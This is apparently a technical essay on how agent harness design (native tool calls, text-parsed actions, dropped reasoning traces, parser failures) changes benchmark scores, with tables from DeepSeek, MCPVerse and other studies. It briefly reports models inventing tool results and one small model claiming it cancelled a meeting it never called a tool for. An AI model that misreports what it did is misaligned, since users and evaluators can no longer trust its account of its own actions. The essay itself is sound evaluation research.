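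With native calls, some mistakes in handling reasoning produce an error. *Responses API*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, describes requests that the server rejected because they contained a function call without its reasoning item. Anthropic's server rejects a request if the harness has rebuilt the assistant message or filtered out certain thinking blocks. A text-parsed harness sends no native calls for the server to check, so it can drop all of the model's reasoning without causing an error.

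Native calling does not guarantee that a harness retains the model's reasoning. A participant in the *Responses API* thread points out that OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has no reasoning items to send back, so a harness could use native calls there and still lose the traces. OpenAI has presented this as a reason to change interfaces. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* told developers that giving o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, access to their previous reasoning items could improve their performance. Anthropic warned that failing to preserve thinking blocks during tool use can break the continuity of Claude's reasoning. Both statements are advice to customers, and experiments are needed to measure how many points a harness loses by ignoring them.

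### Switching reasoning off by accident

A harness can also turn reasoning off altogether, and the person who runs it may not notice. The simplest cause is a difference in defaults between models. When a request doesn't include a thinking setting, Claude Opus 5 thinks but Claude Opus 4.8 does not. An evaluator who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by changing only the model's name would see the combined effect of a newer model and of reasoning, and might credit all of it to the newer model.

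Anthropic describes two less obvious causes. The first is forced tool use, a setting that requires the model to call a tool in its reply. A harness developer might choose it to prevent replies without an action. On models that accept this setting with thinking on, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject the setting.

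The second is a change to the thinking setting in the middle of a turn, between a tool call and its result. The server then disables thinking for that request without returning an error. Anthropic advises developers to check the response for thinking blocks. One missing block proves little, since current models may skip thinking on simple requests, but a long and difficult run without any would be suspicious.

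Turning thinking off can also affect a model's actions. Without thinking, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which a native harness would not detect, and Claude Haiku 5.5 may skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for JSON output. Some of the resulting drop in score may therefore come from failed or missing calls rather than poorer decisions.

A harness can also leave reasoning on but give the model too few tokens to finish it. Claude's thinking tokens count towards the limit on its response length, so a limit that suited an older model may cut off a newer one. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) varied how many tokens small models could use for reasoning at each step. When the limit was too low, the models sometimes did worse than a version that did not reason at all, especially on harder problems, because their reasoning was shallow or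 incomplete.

### What dropped traces cost

Few experiments remove a model's old reasoning traces without changing anything else. MiniMax ran one with its M2 model, removing the thinking blocks from all previous turns before each request. The model could still reason about its next action but could not see its earlier reasoning. MiniMax reports that keeping the traces gave consistent gains across its agent benchmarks, with particularly large gains in deep web research and software engineering. It gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were.

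There are two possible reasons M2 scored lower without its old traces. The traces may contain useful conclusions. Some of the loss may also come from a mismatch with M2's training, because MiniMax trained it on examples that interleave reasoning with actions and results, and designed it to carry its full reasoning forward. A history without traces would therefore be unfamiliar to it. The score is too low as a measure of M2 in either case, but the reason matters for predicting what would happen to a model trained without its old traces.

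*DeepTool* reports the figures that MiniMax omits, though for much smaller models and a different kind of task. He et al. trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to alternate between reasoning, running code and reading the output. They compared a version that carried its reasoning from one turn to the next with one that passed on only the tool outputs. They tested both on six sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

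Keeping the traces improved the result on all seven. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The relative gains were 9.0% on AIME 2024, 11.6% on AMC 2023 (an easier competition), 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 3.2% on MATH500. The AIME 2025 gain looks less solid in absolute terms, since it amounts to ten more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, averaged over eight attempts at each), but luck is a less likely explanation for an improvement on all seven.

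It is hard to say what this implies for agents that work on a computer for an hour. The practice solutions that He and colleagues generated for training averaged about four turns, so the models had few old traces to lose. An agent that takes 40 steps has far more to lose. But an agent that edits files leaves much of its progress on the disk, where it can look it up again, while a half-finished proof has no such record.

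Reasoning between calls made a bigger difference than keeping the traces. He and colleagues also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that did not reason between calls, and it scored 14.2% on AIME 2025. The version that did reason between calls scored 25.8% before any reinforcement learning.

Keeping everything is not always best, because context windows are finite. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, more than 20% of the cases exceeded V3.2's limit of 128,000 tokens, and the model scored 51.4%. DeepSeek then tried several ways to free up space whenever a run had used 80% of the window. The most drastic one discarded the entire history of tool calls and started again with an empty context, which raised the score to 67.6%. This is consistent with the other experiments, because the agent gained from being able to continue past the point where it would otherwise have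 had to stop, despite losing its history. But a harness that keeps long traces and has no plan for a full window may lose more than it gains.

### What switching reasoning off costs

DeepSeek's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest, but may not accurately measure, how much an unsuitable harness lowers a model's score. V3.2 scored 46.4% in Claude Code with thinking on. DeepSeek's way of keeping traces did not work in Terminus, so the company ran the model there with thinking off, and it scored 39.3%.

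The difference of 7.1 points does not isolate any single cause. Between the two runs, DeepSeek changed the harness, the tools, the action protocol and whether the model reasoned. The appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a third run, which helps a good deal:

| V3.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37.1% | 46.4% |
| Terminus | 39.3% | No score |

Within Claude Code, V3.2 scored 9.3 points higher with thinking on than with it off. With thinking off, it scored 2.2 points higher in Terminus than in Claude Code. That difference is small and DeepSeek gives no margin of error, so it doesn't establish that Terminus is the better harness, but nor is there any sign here that a text-based harness hurt the model when reasoning was off. The 7.1-point gap between Claude Code with thinking and Terminus without it seems to come mainly from the loss of reasoning,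 which DeepSeek switched off because of the harness.

Evaluators most need the result missing from the empty cell, which would show how V3.2 performs when it reasons at every step but loses the trace each time. A score near 46% would mean that old traces hardly matter in these tasks, and a score near 39% would mean that fresh reasoning barely helps without them. The 9.3 points measured in Claude Code combine the effects of old traces and fresh reasoning.

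On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score barely changed with the harness or thinking mode. DeepSeek's main score was 73.1%, in its own harness with thinking on. It also tested Claude Code, Roo Code and the non-thinking mode, and all the results fell between 72% and 74%, even though Roo Code is one of the two harnesses that DeepSeek names as unsuitable for its retention rule.

One likely reason is that V3.2 had practiced similar tasks, and a model may need less explicit reasoning for work it has done thousands of times. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on more than 24,000 coding tasks that it built from GitHub issues and their fixes, the same raw material as SWE-bench. Results on other benchmarks fit this explanation. Thinking raised V3.2's score by 7 to 12 points on three tests of tool use (MCP-Universe, MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon), and DeepSeek says it did not use these environments and tools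 in the model's reinforcement learning.

The V4 results weaken the idea that losing reasoning doesn't affect software tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the V4-Pro model with no thinking, at high effort and at maximum effort. For the coding tasks, DeepSeek used a single in-house harness with a shell and a file editor.

| Benchmark | V3.2, off | V3.2, on | V4-Pro, off | V4-Pro, high | V4-Pro, maximum |
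|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

Without thinking, V4-Pro scored almost the same as V3.2 on the two SWE-bench tests. With maximum effort, it gained 7.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, where V3.2 had gained only one. An evaluator who ran both models with thinking off would have concluded that V4-Pro was barely better at fixing software. The maximum setting also adds an instruction to the prompt to work thoroughly, so the comparison with high effort isolates the effect of thinking slightly better. At high effort, V4-Pro still gained 5.8 points.

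These differences on agent benchmarks are large for a leaderboard, but reasoning has a much larger effect on problems that a model answers in one go. On a mathematics competition from February 2026, V4-Pro scored 31.7% without thinking and 94.0% with high effort. Part of that gap may come from the much smaller context window that DeepSeek gave the non-thinking mode in such tests.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) examines this contrast more directly. The benchmark, from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated smart homes, such as turning on the fans in every room where the humidity is above 60%. The researchers ran V3.2 with and without thinking in two settings. In the first, the model received a summary of the whole home and had to answer in one pass. In the second, it started with a basic list of rooms and devices and worked as an agent, using tools to check and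 operate the devices.

Switching off thinking lowered the model's score by 18.3 points in the single-pass setting and by 7.3 points when it ran as an agent. *SMH-Bench* attributes the agent's smaller drop to its tools, which handle part of the task. An agent can look up the humidity in each room one at a time, but a model that answers in a single pass has to pick out the relevant facts and combine them without intermediate steps. The largest single-pass drops came in tasks that involved a user's remembered preferences, questions about the state of the home, several conditions at once or earlier parts of a conversation.

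Reasoning may be worth more than 7.3 points to an agent whose harness suits its model. The agent in *SMH-Bench* follows the ReAct pattern, which began as a text protocol. If the harness returned observations as user messages, V3.2 would have lost its earlier reasoning at each step even with thinking on. The test would then have compared reasoning that started over at each step with no reasoning.

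Evaluators cannot repeat these comparisons on Anthropic's strongest models, because Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reject any request to turn thinking off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejects it, but has a setting that removes the thinking at the start of a response and keeps the model's short progress updates between tool calls.

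## When a harness fails to execute an intended action

A format failure is a step at which the model intended a usable action but the harness could not recognise or execute it. The final score does not distinguish such a step from a bad decision, even if a slightly different parser would have run the command.

### Telling format failures from other failures

Suppose an agent has to delete an old log file in mini-SWE-agent 1.x. If the model puts the right `rm` command in a code block without the required "bash" label, the harness runs nothing. This is a format failure, which a better parser would prevent. A better parser would not help if the model deleted the wrong file from a correctly formatted block (a wrong action), declined to delete anything (a refusal), or listed the same directory for 20 steps without settling on a file (a planning failure).

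A call can also fail because of its content. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) gave 31 models access to language tools, and every call had to name the language by a standard code. Only 42.5% of the calls named the language of the text. Another 49.1% named no language that the tools supported, and 8.4% named a supported language but the wrong one. The harness could read these calls, so a more tolerant parser would not have helped. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes interface validity, meaning that a call's arguments fit the tool's declared contract, from execution validity.

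A model that makes no calls is harder to classify, since it may be unable to make one or may judge that none is needed. The Uralic study checked this by telling each model directly to make a call and by trying every tool-call parser on the inference server. Nine of the 31 models still produced no usable call, and two more wrote calls in a syntax that no parser could read. For these eleven models, a low rate of tool use doesn't measure how well they judge when a tool would help.

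An evaluator can't observe a model's intention, so the definition needs a practical test. A reasonable one is whether someone who saw only the reply and the list of tools could state the exact action the model meant. The unlabelled `rm` command passes this test, but "I should clean up the logs" fails because the reader can't tell which file to delete.

### The common kinds

A harness that parses text can miss an intended action when the model writes "I'll run ls -la to see the files" without opening a code block, or when it uses a marker that the parser doesn't recognize. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) read models' decisions with two parsers. The strict parser accepted only lines beginning with "DECISION:", while the tolerant one also accepted equivalents such as "VERDICT:" and "ACTION:". For one model, the share of unreadable replies fell from 13.2% to 0.5% under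 the tolerant parser, because the model had switched to one of these equivalent prefixes. For a group of 12 frontier models, the share was 2.2% with either parser.

A model may also write more than one action in a response. If it writes `cd src` in one block and `ls -la` in a second, mini-SWE-agent 1.x runs neither.

Quoting errors depend on the protocol. The arguments of a native call are usually JSON, so quotation marks inside a command need a backslash:

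~~~
Valid:    {"command": "grep \"error\" app.log"}
Invalid:  {"command": "grep "error" app.log"}
~~~

A code block avoids this problem because it takes the command as written, but it can fail when the content includes the closing marker. In *ep*, a fix to a tool that predicts code edits, Syvokon describes a parser that looked for closing backticks anywhere in the text. Backticks inside the content ended the block early, and the tool produced wrong diffs (descriptions of changes to a file). Syvokon made the parser accept a closing marker only at the start of a line. The nested bash block that callmephilip reported in mini-SWE-agent caused a similar truncation. These failures are easy to miss because the harness may run the shortened command without reporting a format error.

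Sometimes the action is intact but comes with something harmless, such as a speaker label or a Markdown code fence around a JSON object. The parser in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) removes the fence, and if the rest still doesn't parse, it looks for the first complete JSON object in the reply. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative bomb-defusal game, gives only a warning when the model omits its thoughts section or adds text after the action. Its harness skips the turn if it can't recover a valid action.

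A model trained on native calls may write one into an ordinary text reply:

~~~json
{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"command": "ls -la"}}
~~~

When a model makes a native tool call in mini-SWE-agent 1.x, the harness finds no bash block and returns an error, even though the intended action is clear to a human reader. The opposite mistake, writing a command in a code block when the harness expects a native tool call, can be worse. If the harness treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer, the mistake ends the run.

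The last kind of failure occurs when the model keeps generating text after the action. For example, it writes a block with `ls -la`, makes up a list of files, and then writes a second block that edits one of them. mini-SWE-agent 1.x rejects the reply because it has two blocks. A harness that took the first block would run `ls -la`, but the made-up list would stay in the history next to the real one. A harness that took the last block would try to edit a file that may not exist. Text-parsed harnesses can prevent this with a stop sequence, a string at which the server ends generation. In native calling, a special token often ends generation instead.

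### How small failure rates add up

If each step independently has probability p of a format failure, a run of n steps has no format failures with probability (1 − p)^n. With a 2% failure rate and 50 steps, only about 36% of runs have no format failures (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

If the harness allows one retry at each step, and the retry also has an independent 2% chance of failing, both attempts fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. About 98% of 50-step runs (0.9996^50) would then finish without an unrepaired failure.

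The benefit is much smaller if a model that has just failed is likely to fail again. If r is the probability that the retry fails after a first failure, the formula becomes (1 − pr)^n:

| Chance that the retry also fails | 50-step runs with no unrepaired failure |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 98% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 36% |

Real failure rates vary a lot. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how models reason about their opponents in a game, the parser had to repair 24 of 5,000 decisions by a Qwen3.6 model. At that rate, about 79% of 50-step runs would need no repair. *ReCUBE*, by contrast, reported about 25 format errors per task for gpt-oss-20b.

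An unrepaired failure doesn't always ruin a run. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can try again at the next step, so one failure in a 50-step run may have very little effect. In *GPTNT*, the agent loses its turn while the game goes on.

### Why the second attempt often fails too

The cause of a failed action often remains when the agent tries again. If an agent has to write a file that contains a bash block, the parser will truncate the command each time the agent writes it the same way.

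Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives another reason, which is that the failed attempt stays in the context and makes the next one worse. Yang's model assigns a success probability p₀ to the first attempt and a lower one, p₁, to every later attempt. The chance of success within K attempts is then:

~~~
p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]
~~~

Yang applied this to results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. Yang's formula gives 81.2% when p₁ is 11.3%.

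This is weak evidence that failed attempts contaminate the context. Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2% that the formula then reproduces, so the close match is guaranteed. Tasks also vary in difficulty, and an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. This effect can be large. In Yang's data, another agent, USEagent, solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, where independence would predict 86.7%. Each of its attempts started afresh, with no earlier failure in the context. Yang's data also cover attempts at whole tasks, and a single badly formatted step may have a different effect.

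*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect of a failed call more directly. It tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in ToolShed, a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan took a correct call, introduced a mistake such as a missing argument, and compared how likely the model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail. Among four candidate calls, the faulty one's probability rose from 6% to 54% on average. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, the models never wrote the faulty call before seeing it, but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards.

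Models varied widely around this average. The two smallest models repeated the call in more than 40% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. Gumaan attributes 83% of the rise in the call's log-probability to the presence of its text in the context, regardless of the result's content. The length of the error message made no clear difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect.

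Yang recommends clearing the failed attempt from the context before a retry. Gumaan tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 ToolShed tasks, again with greedy decoding, and exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of failed actions, because a deterministic model given the same input produces the same output. Some randomness in sampling would weaken this effect. A harness that runs at temperature zero, as mini-SWE-agent 1.x did where it could, should therefore change something in the context before retrying. mini-SWE-agent's error message does that, though it leaves the rejected reply in place.

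These numbers may not apply to frontier models, because the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family and Gumaan did not test any model above 1.7 billion parameters. Blocking exact repeats during decoding cut them from 31% to 8% of failed actions but did not raise the share of tasks solved, which stayed at 42%.

The wording of an error message may matter more when the situation has changed since the failed attempt. *GPTNT* reports that instructions such as "produce a valid action" led models to retry the old action, although the state of the game had changed.

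Retries also use up steps and tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, 25 format errors would use a tenth of the 250-step budget. The rejected reply and the error message also stay in the history. If they total 600 tokens at step 10 of a 50-step run, the model processes them again at each of the next 40 steps, which adds 24,000 input tokens. Some harnesses end such runs early. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) warns the model when it repeats a failing call with the same arguments, and ends the run if the streak continues.

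### Kimi K2 and the faults behind a native interface

Native calling needs error handling too. *08 miniswe scaffold*, a set of notes on mini-SWE-agent, reproduces the message that the agent's tool-calling mode returns after a faulty call. It includes a reminder to use the `bash` tool at least once in every response. Such a message can't help when the fault is in the software between the harness and the model.

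vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case in detail. The model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights anyone can run. Moonshot's K2-Vendor-Verifier checks whether a host serves the model properly. It sends about 4,000 requests and counts how many end in a tool call, how many end in an ordinary reply, and how many of the calls fit the declared schemas. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 calls, all of them valid. On vLLM, it made 248, of which 218 were valid.

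The model never made most of the missing calls, so they never reached a parser. On vLLM, 3,705 requests ended in an ordinary stop, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. An evaluator who looked only at the replies could easily have concluded that Kimi K2 tended not to use tools.

The post describes three faults, the first of which caused most of the failures. A chat template normally ends the prompt with tokens that open the assistant's turn, but Kimi's did so only if the server passed a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's code accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passed only arguments that the code named explicitly, so it silently dropped the setting. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. Building the prompt separately and sending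 it to a lower-level endpoint made most of the failures disappear, which exposed the fault. The Kimi team then named the setting explicitly in its code.

The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. An assistant message that contains only a call often has an empty string as its text. vLLM converted that string to a list, but Kimi's template handled only strings, so it inserted `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` into the prompt where there should have been nothing. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both forms.

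The third fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2's call identifiers should look like `functions.search:2`, and the parser split them at the dot to find the tool's name. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, which made the split fail, and vLLM then discarded the whole, otherwise correct call. According to the Kimi team, a common cause is that the model imitates identifiers from another system in its history. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model. The team advised other hosts to do the same, and the author proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the prompts also made the bad identifiers less common.

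| K2-Vendor-Verifier | Moonshot's service | vLLM before repair | vLLM after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema errors | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The text of the post gives slightly different results after the repair, with 971 valid calls and 316 errors. By either count, valid calls more than quadrupled with the same model weights.

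After the repair, vLLM still did not match Moonshot's service, and the share of calls with schema errors rose from 12% to 24%. The author found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not declare, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts generation to the declared tools, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

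I would not count a call to a missing image generator as a format failure if no other tool could make the image, because no usable action was available. gpt-oss's calls to an undefined `apply_patch` are harder to classify, since the model could have made the same edit through the shell. Either way, the host affects the score, because an agent running Kimi K2 could call an undeclared tool on vLLM but not on Moonshot's service.

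### When following the format is part of the test

Gumaan's ToolShed study gives a clear example of a harness at fault. An early version of the prompt showed the required format as a short dialogue with speaker labels. The models copied the label "you:" into their replies, so the parser rejected otherwise readable calls. The models did this at different rates across the harness conditions, which distorted the study's intended comparison. Gumaan discarded the run, removed the labels from the example and made the parser ignore a leading label. These were format failures by the test above, since anyone could tell which call the model meant, and it would have been unreasonable to count them against the models.

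Other failures in the same study are less clearly the harness's fault. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the harness expected a call. For example, it said it had cancelled a meeting when it had not called `cancel_event`. Gumaan treats this as a limitation of a model with half a billion parameters. That seems right when the model claims to have finished, because it has shown no intention of making another call. In a further 5% of actions, the harness was at fault because its 32-token limit cut off the call.

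A model that can't keep to a stated format over a long context is a harder case. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) present TravelBench, a benchmark of 1,100 travel requests with ten tools for tasks such as searching for places and planning routes. They class the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested as lacking native tool calling, so the prompt had to teach these models how to call tools. Even with vLLM's recommended templates, the models often produced calls that the server could not parse or execute, because the calls had broken structures, extra Markdown wrappers or data written in inconsistent notation. Some runs stalled, and Llama 3.1 8B gave no stable results. Cheng and colleagues observed no parsing failures with Qwen3 models, which have native support.

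Cheng and colleagues conclude that the scores of the Gemma and Llama models mix problem-solving ability with the ability to produce executable calls. Among calls that the server could parse, they found schema errors in 33% to 49% of those from two Llama models and 3% to 7% of those from Ministral 3 models. A typical Llama error was to give a place name where the tool required coordinates. This suggests that better parsing would not have closed the whole gap.

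Difficulty with tool calls can also distort how a model's scores compare across tasks. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 4% and 6% on TravelBench's two sets of solvable requests but 90% on the unsolvable ones, where it only had to write a tag saying that the task was impossible. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to caution, but a model that struggles with the tools may also be quicker to declare a task impossible.

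When a model stops following the required format after 60 steps, the step is a format failure even if the intended action is clear. Whether it should lower the score depends on what the test is meant to measure. It should count if the model will use the same interface after deployment, if another program will read its output, or if the task tests instruction following, because the model then needs to produce valid output to succeed. A missing label on a code block should not count in a test of whether a model can repair software, because a developer could fix the parser in minutes. Evaluators can check whether the interface is causing the failures by running the model for just as long under the interface it was trained on. If it still produces broken calls, the problem is probably a limit of the model.

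Accepting more replies can raise or lower a score. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), models labelled claims as true or false in a single reply, and a strict JSON parser rejected 58.3% of one model's outputs. Most of the rejected outputs contained a valid label followed by a paragraph of reasoning, and a relaxed parser cut the rejection rate to 1.9%. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 72.6% on claims that a negation had turned from true to false, but fell from 79.1% to 71.5% on claims that stayed true after rewording. Many of the recovered answers to the latter claims were wrong, and the strict parser had excluded them.

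If a test collects only single replies, an evaluator can apply a new parser to the old outputs, as that study did. After an agent test, the evaluator has to run the agent again with the new parser, because every step after a rejected action depends on the rejection. *Beyond Successful Play* therefore treats corrected conditions as separate runs.

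## How much the choice of protocol changes scores

Format failures and lost reasoning can both lower a score under a text-parsed protocol, but counting them does not show how many points they cost. To find that out, an evaluator has to run the same model under both protocols and subtract. The result is the interface gap:

~~~
interface gap = score with native tool calling − score with text-parsed actions
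~~~

If a model solves 70% of the tasks with native calls and 64% with text, the gap is 6 points. A negative gap means the model did better with text.

The subtraction is informative only if the two runs differ only in the protocol. The evaluator needs the same model version from the same host, the same tasks, and tools with the same names, arguments and output. The instructions should match, apart from the passage that explains how to state an action. The reasoning setting, the sampling settings (such as temperature) and the limits on steps, tokens and time should match too. However, an equal token limit is tighter for the protocol that makes the model write more. The 36-point discrepancy for gpt-oss-120b is not an interface gap in this sense, because the tools differed and other settings may have too.

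### The protocol alone and its total effect

It is hard to hold reasoning fixed, because some models lose their earlier reasoning traces as a result of the text protocol. An evaluator who keeps the traces in both runs measures the effect of the protocol alone. One who lets the text harness drop them, as it would in ordinary use, measures the total effect. A two-by-two design gives both. The scores in this example are invented:

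| | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Native tool calling | 70% | 65% |
| Text-parsed protocol | 68% | 60% |

When the reasoning traces are kept, the text protocol lowers this model's score by 2 points. Dropping the traces as well lowers it by another 8, for a total drop of 10 points, from 70% to 60%. The size of each effect can depend on the other condition. Here the protocol lowers the score by 5 points when both harnesses drop the traces, so a test that dropped them in both runs would overstate the protocol's effect on a model that keeps its reasoning.

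An evaluator can fill the top right cell (native calls without old traces) by stripping the old traces from a native run, as MiniMax did with M2. The bottom left cell (text-parsed actions with old traces) is harder to fill, because the harness has to return old traces to the model without the native calls that usually mark a task as unfinished. An evaluator can write a chat template that does this for an open-weight model, but whether it can be done with a closed model depends on the developer's rules.

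Someone who wants to know how far a leaderboard understates a model needs the total effect. A harness developer needs the separate effects to decide whether to replace the parser or fix the handling of traces. None of the comparisons below covers all four cells. DeepSeek's Terminal-Bench runs have a similar layout, but they compare whole harnesses and switch reasoning off entirely.

### How large a gap has to be to show up

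A benchmark score has a sampling error, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a slightly different result. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves 70% of 500 tasks:

~~~
standard error of one score:    √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 points
standard error of a difference: √2 × 2.05          ≈ 2.9 points
95% margin for a difference:    1.96 × 2.9         ≈ 5.7 points
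~~~

Two scores treated as independent must therefore differ by nearly 6 points before an evaluator can tell them apart.

An evaluator who has the result for each task can compare the protocols more precisely, because both runs use the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, a model solves 30 only with native calls and 10 only with text. The gap is 20 tasks, or 4 points. Its standard error depends mainly on the 40 tasks where the results differ and is about 1.3 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points. A 4-point gap would be convincing in this comparison, but not in one that used only the two totals.

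Some tasks would switch between pass and fail even if the protocol stayed the same. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents cope when users edit the code, gives results for nine models over three runs each on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 3.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Always picking the most likely token does not remove all of this variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, repeated one such run, 49% of the model's numerical answers changed. It is therefore much better to compare protocols using several runs of each than a single run.

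### MCPVerse: small and large toolsets

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, compared the two protocols on 250 tasks, such as looking up flights and editing files. The models used real tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The benchmark has 65 MCP servers with 552 tools between them, and three modes:

- Oracle mode gives the model only the servers that the task needs.
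- Standard mode always gives it 32 servers with more than 220 tools, whose definitions take up about 44,000 tokens.
- Max-scale mode gives it all 65 servers, which takes more than 140,000 tokens.

In the native runs, the harness declared the tools through the model's interface and executed the model's calls until the model replied without one. Lei and colleagues call the alternative prompt-based function calling. It followed a method from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. The harness put all the tool schemas in the system prompt, and the model had to answer with only a single JSON list of calls. The next user message gave the results between `tool_response` tags. The prompt included an instruction not to make up results.

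The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with gaps calculated before rounding. Success rates are averages over three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Oracle: native / text | Gap | Standard: native / text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 / 35.6 | +26.7 | 62.4 / 15.1 | +47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8 / 45.8 | +1.0 | 32.2 / 24.9 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6 / 55.1 | +1.6 | 52.1 / 41.4 | +10.7 |
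| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 / 49.7 | −4.8 | 53.2 / 38.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.1 / 45.5 | −3.4 | 37.7 / 26.9 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7 / 28.9 | −1.2 | 18.9 / 20.7 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 / 42.4 | −0.3 | none / 31.4 | |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 / 68.3 | −0.2 | none / 23.4 | |
| Kimi K2 | 59.4 / 60.6 | −1.2 | none / 16.3 | |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 / 52.7 | +2.3 | 59.1 / none | |

With the small toolsets, the protocol made little difference to any model except Claude Sonnet 4. The other nine gaps average 0.7 points in favour of text. With 250 tasks, two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance variation, so the Qwen models' gains may well be chance. GPT-5 scored the same under both protocols.

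With the large toolset, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 62.4% with native tool calling to 15.1% with text. Lei and colleagues report that it invented tool results in more than 70% of cases, despite being told not to. They attribute this to a mismatch between the format in the prompt and the one in Claude's training. Of the five other models with scores for both protocols, four also did worse with text, by 7 to 15 points.

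That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others. The ban on any text beside the calls may have kept the model from reasoning in its reply before it acted. The paper also doesn't mention a stop sequence, which could have ended the reply before the model made up a result. Claude Sonnet 4 can act through text in at least one other harness, since it solved 33 of 50 SWE-bench tasks in the text-parsed version of mini-SWE-agent. The 47-point gap applies to this model with this text harness, and a better text harness might have closed much of it.

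GPT-5 has no native score to compare with its 23.4% in standard mode because, according to Lei and colleagues, its interface accepted at most 128 tools at the time and standard mode has more than 220. The difference between 23.4% and its native score of 68.1% on the small toolset doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, since the toolset grew as well. With the text protocol, the larger toolset lowered GPT-5's score from 68.3% to 23.4%. Models that could run natively in both modes changed by between -15 and +8 points when moved to the larger toolset, so GPT-5 would probably have scored well above 23.4% with native calls. In another test, the harness gave GPT-5 only the five servers that best matched its own description of what it needed, and it scored 45.0%.

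Some entries in the paper look like copying errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's four scores in max-scale mode are identical to GPT-4o's in standard mode. Claude's native scores in the table above are consistent with the paper's main results, but its text scores appear only once, so a replication would be useful.

### A text protocol with a stop sequence

Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, used a text protocol that prevents invented results. The model wrote each shell command between `<bash>` tags, and the closing tag stopped generation, so the model could not go on to imagine the output. In the native condition, the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, called a shell tool through Amazon's interface, with one call per step. Both versions ran at the same temperature, with a limit of 50 steps. The agent had to classify material from software repositories:

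| Question | Items | Native | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this changed line contribute to the bug fix? | 212 | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Does this review comment discuss a security defect? | 135 | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| What kind of maintenance is this commit? | 129 | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Is this an engineered software project? | 172 | 87.8% | 84.3% |

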